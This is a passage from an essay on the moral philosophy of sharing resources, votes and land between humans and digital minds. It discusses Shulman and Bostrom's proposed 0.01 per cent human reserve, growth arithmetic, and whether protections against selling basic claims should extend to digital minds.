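A sale should need less justification than a taking, because the seller has agreed. On a sliding scale, much smaller needs among digital minds could justify lifting a ban on vote sales than would be required to justify removing anyone's vote by force. But the freedom to refuse may also have a limit. Alexander and Moore think it equally plausible that people lose the right to put their own interests first when the consequences would be terrible enough. A farmer who is normally free to keep a field might have a duty to sell it if a million minds would otherwise die.

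A very high price can itself raise the stakes. If it costs 5,000 dollars to save a life, a woman who sells her vote for a billion dollars can save 200,000 people. Her critics can rightly say that the buyer ought to save them without asking for her vote, but if the buyer won't, she still has a strong reason to sell.

Alexander and Moore consider it a serious difficulty that nobody has explained why a threshold should be 1,000 lives rather than 900 or 2,000. A sliding scale may also be a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to the wrongs a person commits. Threshold deontology therefore cannot supply an exact number of digital minds at which human claims can be overridden.

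### A reserve of one part in ten thousand

Humans and digital minds might avoid many of these conflicts by dividing resources in advance. Shulman and Bostrom compare three divisions: everything to humans, everything to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. A utilitarian would consider the third option about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They suggest that the third might also be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the total so much larger.

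If they are right, blocked exchanges need not deprive digital minds of much. A permanent reserve for humans would take up one ten-thousandth of the total. But part of the reserve would have to be unsellable, or each generation might sell a little more until none was left.

How well humans would live on 0.01 per cent depends on growth. Suppose their average income is 14,000 dollars a year before the split and their population stays the same.

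| Total resources compared with before the split | Yearly income per human from a 0.01 per cent share |
|---|---|
| The same | 1.40 dollars |
| 100 times as large | 140 dollars |
| 10,000 times as large | 14,000 dollars |
| 1 million times as large | 1.4 million dollars |

Ten-thousandfold growth would take about 312 years at 3 per cent a year, or 35 years at 30 per cent. If humans accepted the split before then, they would be poorer than they are now. They would need a guaranteed minimum to keep them from starving until the economy had grown enough.

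The 90 per cent figure also depends on the assumption that extra wealth soon stops mattering much to humans. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that Shulman and Bostrom do not state this assumption explicitly, and that Bostrom had earlier suggested that humans might find expensive new ways to live much better.

The assumption is stronger than the usual idea that each extra dollar matters less. Suppose well-being rises by one step whenever income is multiplied by ten, starting from an income at which life is just worth living. Cutting humans' share from everything to 0.01 per cent divides their income by 10,000, which lowers their well-being by four steps. That is only a tenth of their well-being if they began with forty steps, which would require an income 10<sup>40</sup> times the level at which life is just worth living. Well-being must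 therefore level off much faster than this for the split to be 90 per cent as good. It may level off that fast for people who want a comfortable home and time with their friends, but perhaps not for people who want to live for a million years.

Growth does not create more land on Earth. A 0.01 per cent share of that land would be about 15,000 square kilometres, or less than two square metres for each person now alive. Humans would do better with a larger share of the Earth and a smaller share of everything else. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so once digital minds could collect energy in space, they could leave all of the Earth's sunlight to humans and give up very little. Until then, they would have to give up a much larger share of the energy available to them.

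Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a similar bargain on a larger scale. People with ordinary moral views could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they want because they want different things. The bargain would work less well if both groups cared about the same place, as humans and digital minds might while both depend on the Earth.

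Political power is harder to divide this way, since 0.01 per cent of the votes would protect nobody. Shulman and Bostrom think a good division is harder to maintain than to describe. Forethought adds that a majority may ban things a minority values highly, and that one side may extract concessions by threatening to damage what the other cares about. Humans would need a veto over changes to their reserve, or courts the digital majority could not overrule.

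The reserve could also fail a fixed threshold. If the world's resources could support a quadrillion digital minds, the human share could support 100 billion of them, or 0.01%. Someone who looks only at the number will want to take the reserve, while someone who considers the percentage will probably leave it alone.

### The same blocks for digital minds

If humans may refuse to let their basic claims be bought, digital minds may ask for the same protection. Shulman and Bostrom use a principle of substrate non-discrimination, which holds that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in substrate (the physical material a mind runs on). It would be hard to reconcile this principle with a ban that protected a person's vote but let humans buy the vote of that person's exact digital copy.

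The principle has less force for other digital minds. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* notes that someone can accept it and still hold that machines are not conscious because of what they are made of. Most digital minds will also function differently from humans. A more useful question is whether the reason for blocking each exchange applies to them.

The reason for blocking desperate exchanges clearly applies to digital minds too. Suppose a company offers an obsolete mind another month of electricity if it works without pay and gives up any later claim to be kept running. The mind will be deleted if it refuses, so it is at least as vulnerable as a farmer whose harvest has failed. But a digital mind can safely make some sales that a human cannot. It could sell its electricity for a year, be paused and then resume, whereas a human who sold a year's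 food would starve.

Digital minds may need protection even more than humans do, because someone can design them to be willing sellers. Shulman and Bostrom imagine minds whose strongest wish is extremely easy to satisfy, such as for somebody to press a certain red button at least once. A company could create such a mind, wait for it to receive a vote, and buy the vote by pressing the button. The seller would be delighted, and by its own standards it would have received something enormously valuable. But the company would have chosen those standards, so the seller's satisfaction would be poor evidence that the sale was fair.

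Equal protection does not require equal payments. *Questions about and Objections* compares a higher basic income for humans to disability benefits, which few people consider unfair to those who do not receive them. The rule could give every mind a claim, which it cannot sell, to whatever it needs to stay alive. Humans would be entitled to more under this rule, and so would an old digital mind that ran on inefficient hardware.

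Such a rule would cost far more than a reserve for humans alone, because digital minds can multiply much faster than humans. Requiring anyone who copies a digital mind to post a bond would limit the cost without letting others buy any mind's subsistence.
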